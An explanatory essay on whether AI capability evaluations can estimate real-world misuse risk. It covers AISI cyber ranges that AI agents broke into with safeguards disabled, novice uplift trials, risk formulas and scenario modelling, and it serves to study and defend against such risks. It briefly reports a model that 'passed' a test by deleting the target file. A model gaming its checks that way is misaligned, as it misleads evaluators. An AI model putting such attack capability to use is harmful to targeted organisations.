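# Whether capability evaluations can estimate deployment misuse risk without a stipulated threat scenario

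## Background: capability tests, threat scenarios and risk

Developers and governments test whether AI systems could help someone do serious damage, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a pathogen. These tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a system can do, or help a person do, under set conditions. Misuse risk, by contrast, is the harm that people will cause with the system after its release, which depends on who those people are, whom they attack and who tries to stop them. Most published attempts to estimate misuse risk from capability evaluations rely on a threat scenario, which describes an actor, a target, a method of attack and the conditions under which the attack takes place. The analyst stipulates the scenario, meaning that he or she assumes it rather than inferring it from data. Whether anyone can estimate misuse risk without that assumption is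 an open question.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy as its hardest hacking test yet. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models in the title broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

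So the newest model scored 100%. What does that tell anyone about next year's losses from cybercrime?

The score alone is very weak evidence about misuse risk in deployment. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no human or AI team was responding to intrusions, and a misconfigured router let the models start from a better position than the designers intended. These conditions probably made the score higher than a criminal would achieve against a defended company. But AISI also describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), and better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve on it. It isn't obvious which of these effects is larger overall.

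According to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), people reported $20.877 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, 26% more than the year before, and online fraud made up 85% of the total. In IC3's breakdown, investment scams account for $8.6 billion, business email compromise (tricking a firm into paying the wrong account) for $3 billion, and data breaches, probably the category closest to what Zero Energy simulates, for $435 million. Most of the money is lost when someone persuades a victim to hand it over, and Zero Energy does not test persuasion. The ability to score perfectly on network intrusion might therefore have little effect on the largest categories of loss. It might still matter a great deal for espionage and disruption, whose costs may never appear in complaints to the FBI.

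### Why a score is not enough

Developers nonetheless act on scores. In their published safety frameworks, they set capability thresholds, attach protective measures to each, and test whether a model has crossed one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the frameworks contain no corresponding thresholds for risk.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind assesses misuse risk. Analysts first identify plausible ways an attacker could use a model to cause severe harm. They then identify the capabilities the attacker would need, build tasks to measure them, and decide what score counts as dangerous. If a model scores below that threshold, they conclude that it is unable to do the harm and needs no special protection (an inability argument). If it scores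 above the threshold, testers try to get past the safeguards and record how difficult that is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

Regulators and the public care about how much damage to expect and how likely it is. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours (about 114,000 years of continuous flying). A test score alone is not enough to check an AI model against such a limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that benchmark performance does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes mapping measured capabilities to real harms as still difficult.

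Officials have to give advice anyway. Engadget reports that after the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. That may well be good advice, but a hospital or a bank can't use the 12 out of 12 result to work out how much more it should spend on security.

### What older industries do

Nuclear engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago, when they had to assess accidents that had hardly ever happened. Nuclear power and other dangerous industries developed a practice called risk modelling, which Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide into two parts in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Scenario building sets out the steps that lead from a hazard (the source of danger) to a harm (the damage). Risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity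 to those steps.

In engineering, Kaplan and Garrick defined risk in 1981 as a triplet: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it more briefly as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A capability test score is not a risk under either definition, because it includes neither the probability of an attack nor a measure of the damage. Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model.

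Engineers usually build the scenarios as trees. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it, while an event tree starts from one failure and works forwards through its possible consequences. Analysts take probabilities from records where they exist and otherwise use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates and ranges from specialists. If every step on a path has to succeed, the probability of the path is the product of the step probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

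Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, two AI systems with the same average score across an attack's steps could add very different amounts of risk. If an attack has five necessary steps, four of which succeed 90% of the time and one only 10% of the time, the attack succeeds about 6.6% of the time. A system that makes the four easy steps certain raises this to 10%, while a system that improves only the hard step, from 10% to 50%, raises it to about 33%. The hard step is a bottleneck, meaning a step that an attack requires and that most actors cannot now complete.

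These methods may not carry over fully to AI. Engineers know how a reactor's parts fit together because they designed them, whereas developers train AI models and have no comparable blueprint. Misuse also involves an opponent, such as a criminal, who may seek out the least defended target in a way that a failing pump does not.

Touzet and colleagues argue that estimating risk without scenarios cannot give a comprehensive picture of it. This claim is weaker than it may seem, because an estimate can be good without being comprehensive. A motor insurer can price next year's claims well from past claims, without modelling crashes or explaining why cars collide, because it has a long record and conditions are fairly stable. Records of AI misuse are short, and the systems change every few months. The case for stipulating scenarios rests largely on this shortage of data and should weaken if the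 data improve.

### The four factors

For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues calculate risk from four factors:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

or, in symbols,

H = N × k × p × D

Here H is the harm expected in a year, N is the number of actors who attempt this kind of attack, k is the number of attempts each makes in the year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage when it does. A more general formula would combine N and k into the frequency of attacks. Murray and colleagues separate them because AI might both draw new people into crime and let existing criminals work faster, and an expert may judge the two effects differently.

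As an invented example, suppose 200 criminal groups, none of them using AI, carry out one type of ransomware attack, in which they lock a company's files and demand payment. Each group tries 50 companies a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 10,000 attempts, 200 successes and $100 million in expected harm a year. This is the baseline, the harm expected without the AI system. If access to the system raises every group's success rate to 4%, expected harm doubles to $200 million. The higher success rate is an example of uplift, which is a change in an attacker's success, speed or reach caused by access to the AI system.

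A hacking test bears most directly on p. It has much less to do with N, which depends on factors such as the risk of arrest and what else a skilled person could earn, or with D, which depends partly on the victim's backups and insurance. Because the four factors multiply, modest errors compound, and if all four are 50% too high, the estimated harm is about five times too high. The factors can also move together, since more people would presumably try an attack that had started to work more often. Murray and colleagues say that their models leave this link out.

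The $200 million figure also assumes that all 200 groups can and do use the model. Access is whether an actor can use the dangerous capability despite safeguards and release restrictions. Adoption is the share of actors with access who use the capability for an attack. If half of the groups have access and two in five of those adopt the model, then 40 groups succeed 4% of the time and 160 still succeed 2% of the time. Expected harm is then $120 million, although the model's test score is unchanged.

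### Conditional estimates and forecasts

All these figures are conditional estimates. They hold if the stated assumptions are true, and they carry no claim about how likely the assumptions are. In general form:

H(s, c, a) = N × k × p × D, with each factor estimated for that s, c and a

The letter s stands for the threat scenario, c for the AI system's capability level (such as a test score), and a for the access condition, which covers who can use the capability and how many of them do.

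A forecast is an estimate of what will happen by a given date, with uncertainty about the conditions included. It needs a further ingredient:

F(t) = Σ Pr(s, c, a at date t) × H(s, c, a)

F(t) is the expected annual harm at date t. Pr(s, c, a at date t) is the probability that attackers are then carrying out scenario s with a system of capability c under access condition a. Σ means that the forecaster calculates this product for every combination of s, c and a and adds up the results. The probabilities need not sum to one across scenarios, because several kinds of attack can happen in the same year. However, the scenarios must cover every kind of attack that matters without counting any attack twice.

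In a simplified version of the ransomware example, only the access condition is uncertain. A forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that no group will be using the model next year ($100 million in harm), a 40% chance of the partial use described above ($120 million) and a 10% chance that every group will be using it ($200 million). The probability-weighted forecast is $118 million. The harm added by AI is $100 million in the conditional estimate for full use and $18 million in the forecast. Both figures are correct, but a reader who took the conditional figure for a prediction would overestimate the added harm by a factor of more than five.

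A dollar estimate of risk is easy to mistake for a forecast, because the figure looks the same whichever formula produced it. The research organisation SaferAI's cyber models assume that attackers have complete access to the AI system's capabilities, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that their results "should not be interpreted as a forecast".

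Conditional estimates are also harder to prove wrong. If a risk model implies a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears in the yearly statistics, Murray and colleagues would count that as significant evidence against the model. This is true only if the model's conditions held. An analyst who had assumed that attackers would have full access could fairly reply that they never got it, but a forecaster could not, having already put a probability on access.

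These probabilities are hard to estimate, though, even the one for capability. AISI, which sees many models before the public does, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The baseline is also changing. Losses reported to IC3 rose by roughly $4.3 billion in 2025, while losses in complaints with a recorded link to AI totaled about $893 million, which SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls a minimum. Estimating what AI added requires an estimate of the losses that would have happened without it. Based on these figures, those losses could be large.

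### What "without a stipulated scenario" can mean

People who ask whether capability evaluations can estimate misuse risk without a stipulated threat scenario may mean any of three things, and the answer may depend on which they mean.

A set of stand-alone hacking puzzles has no victim or motive, so it may seem to measure ability in general, without a threat scenario. AISI's Zero Energy test leaves out only one part of a scenario, the attack path. AISI planted no route into the network and left the models to find their own, but it still chose the network, its defences, the starting position and the goal, which was to recover one administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password).

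Or they may mean the risk calculation, which could in principle go from data to harm without specifying an attack path. The crudest version extends a trend. If reported losses keep growing by 26% a year, they will reach about $33 billion in 2027. This calculation uses no attacker, target or test score, but it also doesn't show what difference a new model makes. To estimate that, an analyst would have to connect changes in capability with changes in crime, and Murray and colleagues note that both are changing at once, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

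A third possibility is that the analyst averages or adds up many scenarios, as the forecast formula does. The result then depends less on any one scenario, but the analyst still has to write each one, and also has to choose which to include and how to weight them. In cyber offence alone, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of actor, target and type of attack from their example categories. They model only a selection in detail, and say they gave up breadth to make each scenario specific enough for experts to estimate. Leaving a kind of attack off the list gives it a weight of zero in the total, which is also an assumption.

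## What a capability test shows, and the scenario inside it

Testers settle much of a threat scenario before they run any tests. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes how this is done at Pattern Labs, a company that writes security tests for AI models. Its testers start from the decision that the results will inform. They then choose a threat, narrow it to a specific scenario, identify the capability the attacker would most need, and set the score at which that capability counts as dangerous.

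In the worked example, software developers with no security training use an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. An official has to decide whether to allow the system to be deployed.

| Choice | In the example | What it assumes about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to allow deployment, looking one year ahead in one jurisdiction | Later attacks and attacks abroad don't count |
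| Threat actor | Developers who work at the infrastructure | The attacker is an insider who can already program |
| Critical capability | Lateral movement (getting from one machine to others on the same network) | The attacker already has a way in |
| Task | Writing code that spreads and does damage, such as wiping a server | The harm is sabotage |
| Defences | Security products that the jurisdiction requires of such sites | The site complies with the rules |
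| Pass mark | Success in 10% of attempts | One success in ten is enough to be dangerous |

Each step is reasonable. An official with no nuclear plants in the jurisdiction doesn't need a nuclear scenario, and an insider doesn't need help researching the site from outside. But together the steps turn a broad question about developers and infrastructure into a test of whether a model can write code that spreads through one sort of network. A model could fail that test and still greatly help an outsider looking for a way in.

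The 10% pass mark also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If attempts are independent, an insider who can try ten times unnoticed has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the first failure sets off an alarm, the chance stays at 10%.

Gekker and colleagues leave the attacker's tools, the time limit and the safeguards open in their example, but anyone who runs a test has to specify them. Internet access is a difficult choice because real attackers are online, but a model that is online may look up a known weakness, and then the test no longer measures whether it can find new ones. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access.

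For an AI model, the time limit is usually a budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains that the institute caps its shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens each to compare models over time, and that this understates what the models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, Help Net Security reports, at the $168 mentioned earlier. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens cost less than $6. Prices differ between models, but a serious criminal can spend more than $6, so the cap, which AISI chose purely to make measurement easier, doesn't represent any plausible attacker.

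Testers also assume a scenario when they choose whether to leave a model's safeguards on. Switching them off simulates an attacker who has bypassed them or stolen the model, while leaving them on simulates a customer, perhaps a persistent one. Gekker and colleagues advise deciding in advance whether to measure the whole risk from a system, the increase over what other technology already allows, or the risk that remains while the safeguards hold.

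Only a few choices in designing a test don't depend on a threat scenario. Repeating a test more often makes the score more precise whoever the attacker is, and keeping the tasks out of the training data stops a model from passing by memory. Gekker and colleagues mention a score that would be worthless under any scenario. An AI system had to reproduce the contents of a file, and it got a nearly perfect score by deleting the file and submitting nothing.

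### The attacker that each kind of test represents

In an automated test, an AI agent (a model that runs its own commands and reacts to the results) works on a task alone. The test represents an attacker who can set up an agent but contributes little else. In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model or try to break its safeguards, so they represent an attacker who is already skilled and has time to experiment. A human uplift trial gives the AI system to some participants but not others and compares the two groups' performance. It represents people like the participants, working under the conditions the researchers set.

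In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) recommend automated tests for dangers that human trials can miss, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that achieves more than the attacker would through a chat window. They also warn that trial volunteers may not share the motives and constraints of real attackers.

The choice of test can reverse the result. The research organisation RAND ran a human trial with chatbots from August 2025, in which participants had eight hours to work on a set of capture-the-flag challenges (puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text). The AI produced no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's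 agent Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with stuck processes.

Less than a year after the human trial, anyone who could install an agent could do what the trial's novices couldn't do with AI. The trial might therefore have led a reader to underestimate the threat from novices with AI. Both the models and the set-up had improved, and probably both mattered, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on another model's earlier work on a target, which saved time and money, so some of the speed may not carry over to a fresh target.

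### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

Before Zero Energy, AISI used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, ending with the theft of sensitive data from a protected database. The model has to survey the network, steal passwords, move between machines and reverse-engineer software. It has a standard kit of attack tools and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours.

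In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

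Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65% (a 95% interval). Two equally good models could differ by three or more successes by chance about a quarter of the time.

The average of 22 steps also obscures the difference between complete and failed runs. The three complete runs account for 96 steps, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. An agent working alone that stops at step 18 may not get the data, but a skilled criminal could take over at that point and finish the attack. The scoring rule therefore depends on who the attacker is. Gekker and colleagues suggest pass-or-fail scores where the worry is a model acting alone, and credit for partial progress where the worry is a model helping a person.

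AISI acknowledges that the test network has no active defenders or defensive tools, that a model is not penalized for setting off security alerts, and that the attacker starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) measured how much defenders matter by testing AI attackers on several simulated networks, with and without AI defenders. The attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time without a defender and 0% to 55% of the time with one. In one scenario, the defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In another, the attacker took three times as long and reached 45% fewer machines.

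These networks differed from AISI's, and an AI defender may be better or worse than a company's security staff. Even so, an analyst who used these experiments to set the probability of success in a risk model could justify almost any figure, depending on the defender.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For biological weapons, the equivalent question is whether AI can help a beginner do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

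The participants worked on their own in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals and an inventory of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was whether a participant completed three of the tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus.

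Four of the 77 people with AI managed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

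Too few people finished for the main result to be very informative. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Taken alone, the main result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). An analyst who needs a single number for uplift could therefore defend "no effect", "a modest benefit" or "more than double" from the same trial. The pooled estimate is probably the best of these, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

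The trial also has a built-in scenario. The attacker is a lone beginner with eight weeks, no mentor and a chatbot from mid-2025. Someone else has already bought the materials and set up the laboratory. A trained biologist might get more help from the same models, because an expert can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, or might get less, because an expert has less to learn. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

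Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. They expected AI to more than double the success rate, and both predictions were far too high. Risk modellers often rely on people like these when they have no trial data.

### Drawing the attacks from records

Google DeepMind has tried to give the analyst less freedom in choosing the scenario. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence team. They used these, along with databases of past breaches, to pick seven types of attack, such as phishing, malware and the exploitation of previously unknown software flaws.

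Rodriguez and colleagues then used detailed accounts of past breaches and a survey of experts to find the stages that cost attackers the most time, effort or expertise. They targeted those stages with 50 unpublished hacking challenges from Pattern Labs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, then a recent Google model, solved 11 of the 50, including 1 of the 12 hardest. It did best at avoiding detection (40%) and worst at exploiting software flaws (about 6%), although testers usually pay more attention to exploitation. The researchers judged that the model could not give attackers any breakthrough ability.

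Rodriguez and colleagues compare their set of attacks to the basket of goods whose price economists track to measure inflation. They want to track how far AI reduces the cost of each attack. The comparison is a good one, but it also points to a weakness, because a fixed basket misses people switching to goods that have become cheaper. If AI made a rare type of attack very easy, criminals would presumably move to it, and the basket might not include it. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and plan to keep updating the basket, but an update based on records can only come after attackers have switched.

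The records are also selective. Part of the data covers known hacking groups' use of Google's Gemini, so it leaves out groups that Google hasn't identified and anyone who uses another company's model instead. And attackers mostly use a model for things it can already do. A log from 2024 would contain few fully automated break-ins because the models of the time were not good enough, even if criminals were interested in such break-ins.

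The records alone also don't determine which seven attacks to include. Rodriguez and colleagues selected attacks that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. A simple count can establish only how common an attack is, and judging whether it is likely to benefit from AI partly involves predicting what they want to measure.

So the method still relies on a stipulation, but it mostly replaces the analyst's invented attacker with the assumption that past attackers represent future ones. This is an improvement for common cybercrime, because next year's criminals will probably resemble last year's, and anyone with next year's records can check whether they did. Past records help very little with an attack that has never happened.

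### What a low score can rule out

A low score can support a conclusion about risk that covers many scenarios at once. Suppose every attack in a large group requires the same hard step, most would-be attackers can't do it, and the model can't do it or help anyone else do it. Then the model doesn't enable those people to carry out any of these attacks. The analyst can conclude this without knowing how many such people there are, whom they would target or how much damage they would do.

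This is the inability argument, which Goemans and colleagues worked out in detail for hacking in 2024. They define each threat by an actor, a method of attack and a target, and they want developers to test at least the threats that require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that if a model can't help a beginner find flaws in critical infrastructure software, it is unlikely to be dangerous in more demanding attacks.

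This use of a capability test comes closest to a conclusion about risk without a stipulated scenario. The conclusion also covers attacks that nobody has written down, if they depend on the same step.

The model could still add risk. In the five-step attack described earlier, a model that is useless at the hard step could at most make the four easy steps certain, up from 90% each, which would raise the attacker's overall chance of success from 6.6% to 10%. In general, if q is the chance of getting through every step except the hard one without AI, such a model can multiply the attacker's chance of success by at most 1/q. Here q is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the limit is about 1.5.

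The limit applies only to the chance of success per attempt. A model that does the easy steps quickly could let a skilled gang attack ten times as many companies, and harm could rise tenfold even if the model gave no help with the hard step. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs to better account for AI making attacks larger or more frequent.

The argument also requires the low score to be accurate. Testers have to draw out the best performance that a real attacker could get from the model, which researchers call elicitation. AISI's results show how easily testers can fall short of this. Under the cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks in AISI's set of shorter hacking tests. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. An analyst who had concluded from the capped result that the model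 couldn't do that task would have been wrong.

A model can also fail a test for a reason unrelated to the skill being tested. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, an AISI simulation focused on industrial control systems. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so its failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial systems. A month later, AISI reported that the newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

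Finally, the hard step must be one that attackers can't avoid. A gang that can't break into a company might buy stolen passwords from someone who can. Goemans and colleagues accept that new kinds of attack may not resemble the ones a developer has tested, and they rely on monitoring after release to catch them. They add that harm could occur faster than the monitors can respond.

### How much of the argument survives in 2026

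For hacking, the results of 2026 rule out most of the inability argument. Goemans and colleagues' method depends on models failing at easy attacks, and models now succeed at them. RAND's agents solved challenges that people with technical backgrounds had failed to solve, and Mythos Preview completed an attack that would take a human 20 hours. The two Astra models then broke into Zero Energy, a much better protected network, in all 23 runs they completed. AISI had disabled the safeguards, which is appropriate here because an inability argument has to hold even if the safeguards fail.

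In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that most companies have. Haigh thinks it may still be more secure than many real networks. AISI plans to test models that start outside the network as well as inside it.

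A developer can't base an inability argument on these gaps, though, because that argument requires a model to fail a fair test, and the lack of a test doesn't show that the model would have failed. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* suggests that active defenders can still stop many attacks, but the best attacker it tested was Opus 4.6, which had not managed to finish even The Last Ones.

The argument is stronger for laboratory work by novices, where Hong and colleagues found at most a modest benefit on average. However, they tested models from mid-2025, and their interval is consistent with a success rate more than twice as high.

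High scores don't support an equally general conclusion in the other direction. A perfect score on Zero Energy shows that someone who has the model without its safeguards could carry out one kind of attack on a network with no active defenders. That is evidence about p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but not about the other three factors in the risk formula. The same score is compatible with thousands of extra attacks next year, or with none if nobody with a motive can obtain such a model.

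### Do cyber evaluations miss the real risk?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, complain that many researchers treat success on a hacking test as direct evidence of danger. They argue that a risk estimate must also cover whether attackers will adopt AI and how much harm they will do with it. Adoption depends on whether AI makes an attack cheaper, lets the attacker pursue more victims at once, requires little expertise and helps avoid detection. The harm depends on who the adopters are and whether the technique is new to defenders.

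Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. They found no surge in phishing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though one would have been reasonable to expect because chatbots write fluent scam emails for almost nothing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts such attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing.

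Cormac Herley argues that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, researchers who test how convincing an AI's emails are may be measuring the wrong skill.

They see a precedent in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an AI system, such as an image with changes too small for a person to notice. They count more than 7,700 papers on the topic that cite one early article, but find no documented case of a criminal using the most-studied form of the technique to cause harm in a working product.

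The best reply is that developers have a good reason to run capability tests even if the tests can't estimate losses. When the conditions for the inability argument hold, a low score can justify releasing a model before anyone has been harmed, which crime statistics can't do. The phishing evidence is also weaker than it looks, because a count of reported attacks leaves out how many succeeded and how much they cost. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may just be slow to adopt new tools. By 2025, the FBI was recording hundreds of millions of dollars in losses linked to AI.

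This reply was strong while models were failing the tests, but it is much weaker for hacking now that they pass. A developer whose model has solved Zero Energy can no longer cite a low score, and has to say how many people would use the model to attack someone and how much damage they would do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda said this information was missing, and a harder hacking test won't provide it.

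## Turning a test score into an expected loss: nine cyberattack scenarios

In December 2025, SaferAI published an attempt to estimate these missing numbers. Murray and colleagues set out a general method in one paper and applied it to cyberattacks in another. The method has six steps:

1. Choose the threat scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into risk factors, the inputs to the calculation.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who don't use AI.
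4. Pick tests that bear on the factors.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be at different levels of test performance.
6. Combine the answers into an expected loss in dollars per year.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business. The attackers are a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million to spend. They are affiliates, who carry out attacks under the name of a larger ransomware operation and share the proceeds. The victim has 75 to 250 employees, annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million and fairly basic security. The gang gets in through a flaw in a web application, copies the company's files and then encrypts them, so it can threaten to withhold the files and to publish them. It hopes for a ransom of about $100,000.

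### From 560 combinations to nine

Murray and colleagues classified attackers on RAND's operational capacity (OC) scale, which runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). They took targets from the British and American governments' lists of critical sectors, and methods from the seven types of attack that Rodriguez and colleagues had picked from Google's records. These categories give the 560 combinations mentioned earlier, presumably from five levels of attacker, the 16 sectors on the US list and seven types of attack.

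Murray and colleagues then merged the sectors into four groups and replaced some of the attack types with fuller descriptions, because phishing, for example, is only one step of an attack. They favoured combinations that have been common in the past. They dropped near-duplicates, unrealistic combinations such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, and scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. Four cybersecurity experts helped them refine the list over several rounds.

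| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 (OC1) | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Phishing, then changing the payment details on a real invoice |
| One to three people with about $10,000 (OC2) | Clinics, law firms, schools and similar | Buying stolen passwords, copying data and threatening to release it |
| One to three people with about $10,000 (OC2) | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing for passwords and selling them to other criminals |
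| Criminal syndicate with about $1 million (OC3) | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
| Gang of about ten with $1 million (OC3) | Small business | Ransomware |
| Gang of about ten with $1 million (OC3) | Large company (revenue of $250 million to $1 billion) | Ransomware |
| Leading state-level unit (OC4) | Regional electricity distributor | Sabotage that cuts off tens of thousands of customers |
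| Leading state-level unit (OC4) | Electricity company serving several US states | Sabotage that cuts off about a million customers |
| Top unit of a leading state (OC5) | Large aerospace and weapons contractor | Stealing designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

The two ransomware scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim, as do the two sabotage scenarios. Murray and colleagues included these pairs to see whether AI would let the same attackers move on to larger and better-defended targets.

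No scenario covers transport or the emergency services, although these are one of the four groups of targets. The method also works poorly for attacks that don't happen yet. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. Without AI, the number of such attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any amount of uplift gives zero. An analyst would have to make up a number of attackers, with no past figure to start from.

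The researchers saved effort by leaving out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. If most of the nine scenarios turn out to be riskier with AI, that will be partly because of this selection, so the result won't be an estimate of the share of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

### Breaking the attack into steps

The second step splits each scenario into the four factors described earlier (actors, attempts, probability of success and damage) and then splits the probability of success further. Murray and colleagues decided against drawing a typical company network and tracing every route through it, because a single network can't represent thousands of different ones and data at that level of detail are scarce.

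They instead used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. The model includes a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. For the ransomware gang, the tactics include getting in (initial access), running its own code on the victim's machines (execution), gaining administrator rights (privilege escalation), moving between machines (lateral movement) and gathering files to steal (collection). Experts estimate ten factors for this scenario, made up of its tactics, the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage.

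Murray and colleagues discuss how finely to divide an attack into questions for experts. Narrow questions are easier to match to a test, and the answers show which step is holding attackers back. But an expert who knows how often gangs break into small companies can answer a broad question without listing every method. Splitting that question into specific methods leaves out the ones nobody thought of. Experts may also picture different methods, so their combined answers may describe an attack that nobody would carry out.

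For state attackers, whose methods are often unknown, the researchers mostly use broad questions to estimate the chance of success without fixing the exact path of the attack. They still fix the attacker, the target and the goal, which makes the questions specific enough to answer.

### The baseline

For the third step, Murray and colleagues took figures from police and government agencies, security companies and past cases, mostly from the previous two or three years. An outside expert reviewed each scenario. The evidence is thin because criminals don't publish their failures and many victims don't report attacks. It is especially hard to find out how often a particular step in an attack succeeds.

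Murray and colleagues published their working notes on three steps of a small-business ransomware attack, and each set of notes comes with a warning that the sources are weak:

| Step | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Privilege escalation | 25% | 70% | 90% |
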